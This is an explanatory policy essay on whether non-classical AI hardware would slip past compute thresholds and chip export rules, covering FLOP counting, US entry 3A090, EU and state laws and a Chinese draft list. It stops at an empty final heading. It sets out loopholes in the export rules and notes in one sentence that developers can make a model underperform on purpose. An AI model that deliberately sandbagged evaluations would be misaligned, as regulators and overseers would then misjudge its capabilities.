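# Would quantum or other non-classical hardware break compute-based AI governance?

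## How AI rules use computing power, and which hardware they were written for

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips and the amount of calculation that developers use to build or run it. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train, and the United States restricts exports of chips whose calculating speed exceeds a set threshold. Officials drafted both rules with classical digital chips in mind, which represent numbers as bits and process them with logic gates. These chips include graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the central processors in ordinary laptops.

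Engineers are also building machines that compute with quantum states, electric currents, light, pulses or controlled randomness. Some of these machines perform no operation that corresponds neatly to one addition or multiplication. If they became useful for AI, a developer might train a large model without crossing any threshold, or buy a powerful machine that no export rule covers. Whether this would happen depends partly on legal wording and partly on whether physics allows such machines to train or run useful models.

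*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that further compute controls would probably increase adversary countries' incentive to develop an alternative computing ecosystem. That ecosystem could consist of conventional chips from other factories, but the incentive also applies to unconventional ones.

### Operations, speeds and bit lengths

A neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, consists largely of tables of numbers, its weights or parameters. To process an input, a chip multiplies the input by these tables. Suppose a table has two rows, (2, 0.5, 1) and (1, 3, −1), and the input is (4, 2, 1). The two outputs are then:

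- 2×4 + 0.5×2 + 1×1 = 10
- 1×4 + 3×2 + (−1)×1 = 9

For each row, the chip starts a sum at zero, then multiplies each weight by its input and adds the product to the sum. Each multiplication with its addition is called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. The example takes six MACs, one for each weight. Engineers conventionally count a MAC as two operations, so the total is twelve. (A strict count would give ten, because the first addition in each row only adds to zero.) A second input of three numbers would double the total to 24. In general, multiplying an *m* × *k* table by a *k* × *n* table takes *m* × *k* × *n* MACs, or twice that many operations.

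When the numbers are in floating-point form, each of these operations is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. In this binary version of scientific notation, the chip stores some significant digits and an exponent, so a fixed number of bits, called the bit length, can cover both very large and very small values. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe 16 bits as the publicly known industry standard for training, with 8-bit formats gaining ground. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and a GPU typically performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The US export score, total processing performance, takes bit length into account, but the European Commission (2025) tells model providers in its guidelines to count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

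FLOP totals measure an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures speed, and Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, asks writers on the subject to keep the two distinct. Training thresholds are set in FLOP, while chip specifications use FLOP/s or TOPS (trillions of operations of any type per second). Nvidia's H100, a GPU for data centres, peaks at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. No chip sustains its peak speed, because it spends part of its time waiting for data, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for training language models at 20% to 60% of peak. At 40%, a single H100 would need roughly 800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the figure at which the AI Act's extra duties begin, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

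### Estimating the compute of a training run

A developer can estimate the total from the design of the model before training starts. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, when the model processes a token to make a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one MAC. A model with *N* parameters thus performs about 2*N* operations per token. The backward pass then works out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the error. It costs about twice as much, because the chip has to calculate the corrections to the parameters and also carry the error back to the preceding layer. That adds 4*N*. Over *D* training tokens the sum comes to:

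training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the texts, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* counts only the active parameters.

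The hardware-based alternative is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 GPU-hours. At a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, that is about 10²³ FLOP.

The two methods roughly agree on conventional chips, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. On other hardware, the choice could determine whether a count is possible. The hardware method needs a peak speed in FLOP/s, and a machine that calculates with light or quantum states may have no such figure. The formula 6 × *N* × *D* doesn't depend on the machine, so a regulator could apply it to any hardware, provided that the developer still trained the model with forward and backward passes. That is not a safe assumption for every machine. Erben and colleagues nonetheless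 recommend the hardware method as the main one for regulators, because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a developer's designs. These are good reasons when developers train on GPUs, but the method they support depends more heavily on GPUs than the formula does.

### Why regulators chose compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They first argue that compute is important to the most capable models. The compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, and developers paid for it because more compute reliably produced better models. They then argue that governing compute is feasible because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a few firms control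 its supply. Some of these four properties depend on digital hardware more than others.

Compute is detectable because large AI systems need large buildings and a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. The same argument would also apply to non-classical hardware if it were as large and used as much power, but hardware that did the same work on a small fraction of the power would be harder to find from outside. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that, even with GPUs, an observer who locates a data centre cannot tell from its location what is running inside.

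Any physical computer is excludable, whatever its hardware. Whoever holds the machine can keep others from using it, and while one person uses its capacity nobody else can. Access to a quantum computer in a refrigerated laboratory is, if anything, easier to restrict than access to a GPU. Data and algorithms are not excludable in this way, as the US government found in the 1970s when it failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

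Digital hardware matters most for quantifying compute. Officials can count chips of any kind and measure how much power a machine draws, but the rules rely on the number of operations, which can be counted only on a device that performs distinct operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, likewise describes quantifiability in terms of floating-point operations (FLOP), calling them a measurable proxy for AI capability. Proposals for meters built into chips rest on the same assumption. Several of the designs that Ansari reviews would track FLOP, and one would adapt performance counters already in the H100.

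The concentration of supply is specific to one way of making one kind of chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relies on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Hardware that works with older and larger circuits, or with other materials, might need neither company. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the supply chain could change, and Ansari suggests it may change even for ordinary chips because China is investing in its own chipmaking.

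Sastry and colleagues considered alternative hardware in a footnote. They judged quantum computing to be probably distant and poorly suited to training AI models. They thought neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells, would be useful mainly for running models and would likely need the silicon supply chain in the short term. They called optical computing mostly speculative, and added that new hardware might improve efficiency but would not remove the need for computing power. These brief assessments date from early 2024, and only the one on quantum computing has a citation. Even if developers still need computing power of some kind, as they may well do, regulators could lose the means to count it.

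### The machines in question

"Non-classical hardware" is a label of convenience for five kinds of machine that have little in common physically.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, physical systems that can be in a weighted combination of 0 and 1. A group of qubits can be in a weighted combination of all the bit strings with one bit per qubit. Operations change the weights, and a final measurement returns one bit string at random, with probabilities that depend on the final weights. Because physical qubits are prone to error, designers combine many of them into one reliable logical qubit.

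An analog electronic chip represents a number as a continuous quantity such as a voltage. In a common design for AI, each weight is the conductance of a memory cell, so the current through the cell equals the input voltage times the weight. Currents on a shared wire add up automatically. Converters at the edges translate between these currents and digital numbers.

Optical chips encode numbers in the brightness or phase of light. Components scale each beam by a weight, and a detector adds several beams together.

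Neuromorphic hardware usually takes the form of spiking chips, in which many small units exchange brief pulses and each unit works mainly when a pulse reaches it. Some of these chips are built from ordinary digital logic, so they are "non-classical" only in a loose sense.

A probabilistic chip contains elements that flip at random between 0 and 1, and neighbouring elements can shift each other's odds. A network of these elements produces random samples from a distribution the designer chose, whereas a GPU has to generate such samples through arithmetic.

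### Training a model and running it

Training sets a model's parameters, and inference uses the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2*N* operations per token, compared with 6*N* for training. The hardware demands differ by more than this ratio. Training hardware has to rewrite the parameters repeatedly in small steps, while thousands of chips exchange results at high speed. In inference the parameters stay fixed, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that a few dozen chips may be enough to run one copy of a large model. A device that holds each weight as a physical property of its material may therefore suit inference but not training. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that the two workloads also look different from outside, because inference clusters need constant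 internet traffic to serve customers, while training clusters typically read data stored on site.

A single training run uses far more compute than a single answer, but models produce a great many answers, and Amazon's cloud division has estimated that inference makes up 90% of its AI workload. A machine that could only run models, not train them, might therefore become commercially important but have almost no effect on the training thresholds.

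Developers now mix training and inference. They let a model generate text or attempt problems, which is inference, and then train on the results. The European Commission tells developers to include the forward passes that generate synthetic training data when they count training compute, unless the data are publicly accessible. Hardware that cannot train a model could therefore still do part of the work that counts towards a training threshold. Ansari adds that models increasingly gain ability from extra computation during use, so the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

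### Four ways a rule can fail

A compute rule can fail to work on new hardware for four separate reasons. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition gap | The wording of the rule does not reach the hardware. | A threshold covers operations on floating-point numbers, and an analog chip adds currents. |
| Counting gap | The wording reaches the hardware, but there is no agreed way to count its operations. | A rule covers operations of any type, and experts disagree on how many a beam of light performs as it crosses a chip. |
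| Proxy gap | The count is correct but no longer indicates the cost or capability that the rule assumed. | A new machine trains a leading model with a hundredth of the usual operations, and the model stays below the threshold. |
| Supply gap | Manufacturers can make the hardware without the chips, tools or factories that governments control. | A firm makes AI chips in an old factory that has no EUV machine. |

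One machine can fall into several of these gaps at once. The proxy gap also exists on ordinary GPUs, since better algorithms every year reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance. Non-classical hardware therefore matters for the proxy gap only if it would widen it faster than regulators already have to expect.

Definition gaps look the easiest to repair because a legislature can reword the rule, but rewording may only replace one gap with another. If lawmakers changed "floating-point operations" to "operations", the rule would probably cover the analog chip in the table, but the chip's owner would still have to work out what to count.

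## What counts as a controlled chip under US export rules

The United States controls exports by sorting goods, software and technical knowledge into numbered entries on its Commerce Control List. Each entry describes an item and gives the reasons for controlling it, and those reasons determine which destinations require a licence. The main entry for AI chips is 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency that keeps the list, created this entry in October 2022, along with 4A090 for computers that contain such chips. Exports to China needed a licence under both entries, and the agency reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial. In January 2026 the agency's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for certain chips.

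The classification also matters for chips made abroad. A foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to chips that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, if the chips fall under 3A090 or a related entry. If a foreign firm's optical chip falls outside these entries, US law may not apply to it.

### The October 2022 entry

The original version of 3A090 covered chips that met two conditions. The chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting traffic with volatile memory (working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off). It also had to score at least 4,800 for calculating speed. For digital processors, the score was the speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) multiplied by the bit length of each operation, so a chip could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion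 16-bit ones.

One paragraph covered "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" computing units, and another required exporters to add up the scores of all the analog and digital units on a chip. The technical notes defined a computing unit broadly, as anything that receives one or more inputs, produces one or more outputs and may hold adjustable weights. The examples included artificial neurons, analog multipliers, spiking units and units based on photonics or non-linear optics. They also included memristors (components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them), spintronics (which uses the magnetic orientation of electrons) and magnonics (which uses magnetic waves). Because these were only examples, a probabilistic element that responds to weighted signals from its neighbours would probably have fitted the definition too. Qubits were not on the list, and the agency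 later wrote a separate entry for quantum computers.

The 2022 text therefore left no definition gap for most of the hardware in question, as long as it was an integrated circuit. It also dealt with the counting gap, using two conventions.

By one convention, a unit performed 2*N* − 1 operations each time it updated an output from *N* inputs. The notes counted every adjustable weight as a further input. For the earlier table with two rows of three weights, *N* was therefore six, and each row took 11 operations, for a total of 22. Without the weights, *N* would have been three and the total ten, which matches the strict count. On a large array, including the weights gives almost four operations per MAC instead of the conventional two.

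The other convention set a bit length for analog chips. A voltage or a beam of light has no bit length, so the agency multiplied analog TOPS by 8, as if every analog operation were an 8-bit one. Exporters therefore did not have to work out the chip's actual precision.

Both conventions applied to the theoretical maximum speed, with all units working at once, and officials used the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. This was harsh on spiking chips, which may never come near that maximum in use because most of their units are idle at any given time.

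### The October 2023 rewrite

The agency received 43 comments on the 2022 rule, several of them about how to calculate TOPS. One commenter pointed out that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition. Another asked for a formula. A third worried that "bit-manipulation operations", which the notes also counted, could mean almost any processing of data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. After working with its technical advisory committee, it dropped the idea of a practitioner's guide and rewrote the entry with a simpler calculation based on "objective criteria".

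Paragraph 3A090.a has since covered integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units" that meet either of two tests:

- a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more

Paragraph 3A090.b covers slower or less dense chips, in two bands. The first covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92. The second covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

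The formula for TPP is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of MACs per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The exporter uses the bit length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied and adds up the results for all processing units on the chip. The factor of 2 converts MACs into operations, so for most chips TPP is the TOPS figure on the data sheet times the bit length. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 at its 16-bit peak.

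The new entry drops the old one's condition on transfer speed, which had let Nvidia sell versions of its leading chips with slower connections, the A800 and H800, in China. The agency told one commenter that it was retaining the transfer rate in the revised 3A090, but neither of the new paragraphs contains it. It remains in 3A991.p, a lower entry discussed below.

None of the agency's answers to the six comments on 3A090 mentions analog, photonic or spiking units. The agency presented the rewrite as an expansion of the 2022 controls. That was true for GPUs, but for chips that multiply with currents or light, the text became narrower, or at best less clear. The agency's reasons don't show whether this was deliberate. Officials may have thought that no analog chip came near the limit, or that the new wording still covered the ones that mattered, or they may have overlooked these chips while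 simplifying the arithmetic. The complaint about undefined operations was fair for processors that execute instructions, but the 2*N* − 1 rule did define the count for analog units, and the agency removed it too.

### Two readings of a hybrid chip

Besides its analog array and converters, an analog AI chip usually has digital circuits that move data and schedule work, and often a digital processor for steps the array handles badly. Does such a chip fall under the 2023 entry, and if so, which of its units count?

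On a wide reading, the phrase about digital processing units only describes what a chip must contain. A hybrid chip has at least one such unit, so the entry covers it, and the exporter then computes its TPP over "all processing units on the integrated circuit". The formula doesn't require those units to be digital. An array that multiplies inputs by weights and adds the products performs multiply-accumulates, whether it uses transistors or light. The entry's examples also include "in-memory processors" and "neural processors", two common names for analog designs.

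The grammar allows a narrow reading. The entry covers circuits having digital processing units "having either of the following", and the second "having" may refer to the units rather than the circuit. If so, the digital units themselves must reach the threshold, and "all processing units" means all the digital ones. The entry's history also supports this reading. The agency deleted a separate paragraph for analog units and a rule for adding mixed scores, and lawyers commonly argue that a deletion must have been meant to change something.

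The wide reading better suits the purpose of the control, since it would be strange to require a licence for a GPU but not for a much faster chip with the same use, only because the faster chip multiplies differently. This reading is most convincing for a chip with a substantial digital processor next to its analog array. It is weaker where the digital part is only control logic that does no arithmetic on the data, because the entry does not define "digital processing unit" and a sequencer that opens and closes switches may not be one. An exporter in doubt can ask the agency to classify a product, but the answer does not settle the question for other exporters.

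A chip with no digital processing unit is outside the entry on either reading. Designers could therefore avoid the entry by putting the analog array on one chip and the digital processor on another. Putting both chips in a single package would probably not be enough, since the control list treats multichip circuits as a type of integrated circuit. Using two packages on the same board might be enough, but all the data passing between them would have to cross the board.

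### Performance density and older factories

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It is meant to stop a manufacturer from selling several small, efficient chips that each stay under the TPP limit. The exporter counts only the area of logic dies made with non-planar transistors. A die is a single piece of processed silicon, and a package may hold several. In a non-planar transistor, the channel that carries the current stands up from the surface and the gate that switches the current wraps around it, whereas in a planar transistor the channel lies flat under the gate. Most chipmakers switched to the non-planar design at the generations they call 16 or 14 nanometres.

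Analog and optical chips often don't need such small transistors. If a factory makes the whole chip on an older process, the countable area is zero, so calculating the density would mean dividing TPP by zero. The entry has no instruction for this case. The sensible interpretation is that the density tests cannot apply, which leaves only the 4,800 TPP test. Officials may have intended this result for conventional chips, because an old process could hardly deliver a competitive GPU. But an analog chip made on an old process might be competitive, and its limit would be three times the lowest limit for a modern chip.

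Mixed packages lead to stranger results, because the outcome can depend on a component that does almost none of the calculation. Suppose that an optical die of 600 mm² shares a package with a digital controller of 50 mm², and that the pair has a TPP of 2,000 on the wide reading. If the controller has non-planar transistors, the exporter divides 2,000 by 50 to get a density of 40. That is nearly seven times the upper limit, so the package needs a licence if the maker markets it for data centres. If the maker keeps the optical die but switches to a controller with planar transistors from an older factory, no area counts and the package needs no licence.

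### Two chips under both versions

Two examples show how much depends on the wording. Chip A is a modest optical array that takes 64 8-bit inputs and multiplies them by a 64 × 64 table of adjustable weights a billion times per second (1 GHz). Chip B is a much more ambitious analog design whose maker advertises 470,000 TOPS with 4-bit inputs.

In the 2022 version, each output of chip A depends on 64 inputs and 64 weights, so *N* is 128 and each update takes 2 × 128 − 1 = 255 operations. The chip updates 64 outputs a billion times per second, which comes to 16.3 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by 8 gives a score of about 131. In the 2023 version, the array performs 64 × 64 = 4,096 MACs in each cycle, or about 4.1 trillion per second, so TPP is 2 × 4.1 × 8, or about 66. The 2022 score is about twice as high because the old notes counted the weights as inputs.

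The old version could also yield 66 for the same chip, so the commenters had reason to call the calculation unclear. If the maker's brochure followed the industry convention and gave 8.2 TOPS, an exporter could have relied on the instruction to use the manufacturer's highest claim and calculated 8.2 × 8 ≈ 66.

For chip B, both versions start from the advertised figure of 470,000. The old score is 470,000 × 8, or 3.76 million. If the analog units count, the new score is 470,000 × 4, or 1.88 million.

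| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 score (limit 4,800) | about 131 | 3.76 million |
| TPP if analog units count (limit 4,800) | about 66 | 1.88 million |
| TPP if only digital units count | close to zero | close to zero |

Chip A is far below the limit in every row, so the change of wording made no difference to whether 3A090 covers a device of this size. A maker would have to put 37 such arrays on one chip to reach 4,800 under the old count, and 74 under the new one. Chip A would also have fallen short of the old transfer-speed condition, which required a total of 600 gigabytes per second. With 8-bit outputs, it takes in and sends out 64 gigabytes per second each way, for a total of 128.

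Whether chip B is controlled depends on how the rule's wording is read. On the wide reading, its TPP is nearly 400 times the limit and equal to that of almost 120 H100s. On the narrow reading, it hardly counts as a computing chip, because its digital part only moves data. Under the 2022 text, it would clearly have exceeded the performance limit, but the maker could still have avoided the controls by keeping its connections to other chips below 600 gigabytes per second.

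Bit length is another weakness in the new formula. Chip A is scored at 8 bits because its converters accept 8-bit numbers, but the precision of the light signals inside the chip is limited by noise. A maker who sold the same array with 4-bit converters would halve its TPP. GPU makers have the same choice, but they usually offer several bit lengths on one chip, and the exporter must then use the one that gives the highest TPP. An analog chip with a single set of converters has only one bit length, so officials have no other TPP to compare.

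Finally, the rule relies on advertised performance. The exporter calculates TPP from the highest theoretical peak claimed in the maker's literature, so chip B would need a licence even if it never sustained a hundredth of that speed. This spares officials from having to test anything, but it also gives a young company that advertises a very high peak a reason to prefer the narrow reading.

### Entries that might still apply

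A chip outside 3A090 may fall under another entry. The widest is 3A991.p, which the agency added in 2022 for slower chips. It covers any integrated circuit not specified elsewhere that performs at least 8 TOPS or exchanges at least 150 gigabytes per second with other chips. The 2022 text is not limited to digital units, and under its notes the individual steps within a matrix operation count toward the TOPS figure. Chip A, at 8.2 TOPS, would be just above the threshold. In its 2023 rule, the agency made what it called a conforming change to 3A991.p.

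The related entry 4A994.l covers computers that contain a chip above the limits of 3A991.p. Its technical note includes "hybrid computers" and analog computers, so the agency did consider analog machines when it wrote the lower tier. It gave 4A090 the same note in 2022, but a computer only falls under 4A090 if it contains a chip that meets the limits of 3A090. Once the text of 3A090 began by specifying digital units, the mention of analog computers in 4A090 had much less effect.

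3A991.p and 4A994.l do little to restrict trade with China. The agency controls both for anti-terrorism reasons, which in 2022 meant that exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea needed a licence. An exporter to China needs one only if some other rule applies, for instance because the customer is on the government's list of restricted entities or is building a supercomputer. The supercomputer rule defines a supercomputer as a machine that delivers at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ FLOP/s) at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits within a given volume. An analog machine that works at 4 or 8 bits would not count, however fast it was, although its chips would need a licence if they were going into a conventional supercomputer.

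Entry 4A004 is older and potentially much stricter. It covers "optical computers", "neural computers" and components specially designed for them, with no performance threshold. The government controls them for national security reasons, so exports to China need a licence. The entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among some forty countries, so other members have it in their own lists too. However, its definitions suit an earlier generation of machines. To count as an optical computer, a machine must represent data with light and have computational logic elements "based on directly coupled optical devices". Chip A passes light directly between optical components, but the results return to electronics after each multiplication, and it is debatable whether a device that scales a beam is a logic element. To count as a neural computer, a machine must be able to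 change the weights and number of its own connections based on previous data. This describes hardware that learns, so a chip that runs a finished model with weights loaded from outside may not qualify.

Whether a chip is controlled may also depend on the product that contains it. The Bureau of Industry and Security told a commenter that 4A090 applies only to general-purpose computers, and that it does not classify network security appliances or DNA sequencers as computers. The Bureau also did not intend the 2022 controls to cover telecommunications equipment. Optical chips have roots in telecommunications, so a company that makes them could have plausible reasons to describe a product as something other than a computer.

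The note to 3A001.a, one of the entries for components, lists optical integrated circuits as a type of integrated circuit, which confirms that chip A is legally a "chip". To be controlled under this entry, it must also match one of the numbered descriptions. One of them, 3A001.a.6, covers optical circuits for signal processing that have an internal laser diode, an internal light detector and waveguides (channels that guide light across the chip). Many designers supply the light from a separate laser, so their chips fall outside this description. Another, 3A001.a.9, contains only the words "neural network integrated circuits", with no definition and no minimum speed. Taken literally, it would cover the small neural processor in an ordinary phone, which is hard to reconcile with the careful limits in 3A090. An official could try to use it to stop the export of an analog chip, but the exporter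 would have good grounds to object.

These entries probably make it risky to ship a powerful optical or analog machine to China without asking the agency first. But they don't replace the paragraph the agency deleted in 2023, which both described the hardware and gave a number to compare with a limit. Some of the remaining entries include a number but do little to restrict exports to China, while others have serious consequences for those exports but it is doubtful that their descriptions cover such machines.

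### The foundry presumption

A foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, often cannot tell how fast a finished product will be, because it receives a layout, makes the dies and may send them elsewhere for packaging. A customer could misstate a design's purpose and receive AI chips that needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this with new procedures for foundries and for the companies that package and test chips.

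The rules centre on a presumption. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export an advanced logic chip, the agency presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. The exporter must get a licence or overcome the presumption. An April 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) describes three ways to overcome it, which depend on approved chip designers, authorised chip designers or approved packaging companies. Under the 2025 rule, a packaged chip from a designer with neither status could go through if it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

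The presumption that a chip is controlled covers logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or below and chips with non-planar transistors. A hybrid chip from a leading foundry is therefore presumed to be controlled whether or not its multipliers are digital, and its designer has to show otherwise. In practice, this could matter more than the dispute over what counts as a digital processing unit, because a foundry has good reason to be careful and no reason to defend its customer's reading of the rule's wording.

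The presumption never applies to an analog chip from an older factory. Where it does apply, transistor count is a poor guide to the power of an analog or optical chip. A low count is good evidence that a GPU has low performance, but an analog or optical chip may do its multiplying without transistors, for example by using light. If its brochure is right, Chip B could do the work of many GPUs with far fewer than 30 billion transistors.

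### The rule of November 2026

The latest major change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and is mainly about renting computing power. From 2009 until then, the agency held that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips that it could not have bought without a licence.

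The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also adds a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. It repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced. Finally, it gives designers in places where the chips need a licence fewer ways to overcome the foundry presumption, which would make it harder for a Chinese designer of hybrid chips to use an advanced foundry.

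*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, lists the same four changes. Neither that list nor the agency's own summary includes a new definition of a controlled chip. The rule does amend the part of the regulations that contains the control list, but the repeal of the Diffusion Rule and the changes to the foundry presumption would account for that. The 2023 wording, which refers to digital processing units and uses the TPP formula, therefore still appears to be in force.

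The rule also uses TPP to define "significant" computing power, which means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, whether in one data centre or across several linked ones. That is equivalent to about 750 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers items in 3A090 (except memory chips) and 4A090, and related items in other entries. The uncertainty about a single analog chip therefore extends to a whole data centre. Seven of chip B would cross the threshold if its analog units count, but if they don't, an operator could install thousands and rent them to a Chinese developer without needing a licence under this rule.

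## What counts as an operation in training-compute thresholds

Export rules rate a chip by its speed (TPP), regardless of how its owner uses it. A training-compute threshold applies to the total work that goes into one model, so regulators need a unit of work they can add up over months and across thousands of chips. The main texts all use some version of "operation" as that unit, but they qualify it with different adjectives. On non-classical hardware, the choice of adjective can determine whether the law covers a model.

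### The European definition

Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission's 2025 guidelines add a lower figure, 10²³, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission first proposed 10²² and raised the figure after a public consultation.

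The Act also defines its unit, the floating-point operation, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (reproduced in Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition*). It describes these as real numbers that computers "typically" store as an integer with a limited number of digits, scaled by an exponent.

An analog chip multiplies a voltage by a conductance. Neither is an integer with an exponent, so on a strict reading the chip performs no floating-point operations. Two words in the definition allow a wider reading. "Typically" implies that other representations are possible, so a conductance that stands for 0.5 might count as an unusual representation of the floating-point number 0.5. "Involving" might also cover a calculation whose inputs were in floating-point form before a converter turned them into voltages. EU courts give weight to a law's purpose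 as well as its wording, and the purpose here is to find models with a very large training effort. The wider reading therefore has a fair chance of being accepted, but a provider could contest it in good faith.

The word "assignment" causes a different problem. An assignment stores a value, so a literal count would include writing each new sum. A MAC would then be three operations instead of two, and the usual estimate of 6 × *N* × *D* (*N* parameters, *D* training tokens) would become 9 × *N* × *D*. The Commission's worked example uses a factor of six, so in practice the Commission already follows the engineers' convention rather than the letter of the definition. This makes it somewhat easier to argue that it should count analog MACs the same way.

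### American state laws and bills

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also referred to "integer or floating-point" operations. The repealed AI Diffusion Rule included an export control on model weights, also set at 10²⁶ operations.

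California's wording includes "integer" operations, so it also counts training that a developer does with whole numbers on ordinary chips. An analog array with 8-bit converters takes in and returns whole numbers, so it appears to do integer arithmetic, although it computes with currents internally. California's wording doesn't settle whether the array's inputs and outputs or its internal process should determine what counts, but the argument for counting the array is stronger there than in Europe.

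New York's original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, used a broader phrase. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ "computational operations" and cost more than $100 million in compute. An analog multiplication is plainly a computational operation. In March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that replaced this definition with one modelled on California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The legislature seems to have wanted uniform rules for developers, but the change also narrowed the text for non-digital hardware, much as the 2023 rewrite narrowed the export entry for AI chips.

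Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, but it has not become law. The bill's duties depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A size test based on revenue would work the same way whatever hardware the developer used. A federal law would still have to define which models count as frontier models, and if Congress used the states' phrase, it would be just as unclear how the definition applied to analog chips.

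### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they proposed to ban or restrict. Chan (2026) counts 23 AI technologies on the list in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, though despite that headline, the restrictions were still only proposed. The ministries took comments until 15 November, but exporters had to register transfers of the listed technologies from the day of publication, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

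The item on large models has three alternative tests, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out from the Chinese text. A developer would need a licence to export a model if any one of these applied:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

Token Runner translates the unit as "operations". If the Chinese term means floating-point operations, as is usual in the industry, the draft has the same problem with analog chips as the European text. This problem matters less here because the other two tests don't involve counting operations. The number of parameters is the same whether a chip stores them as bits or as conductances, and a ranking depends only on what the model can do.

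The ranking test also has weaknesses. Erben and colleagues point out that developers can deliberately make a model underperform, and that nobody can test a model before it exists. The second objection is weaker for an export rule, since developers usually export a model after training it. The draft also has a large gap unrelated to hardware, because Chinese firms could still offer restricted models abroad through an app or a programming interface without a licence.

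### Spikes and quantum gates

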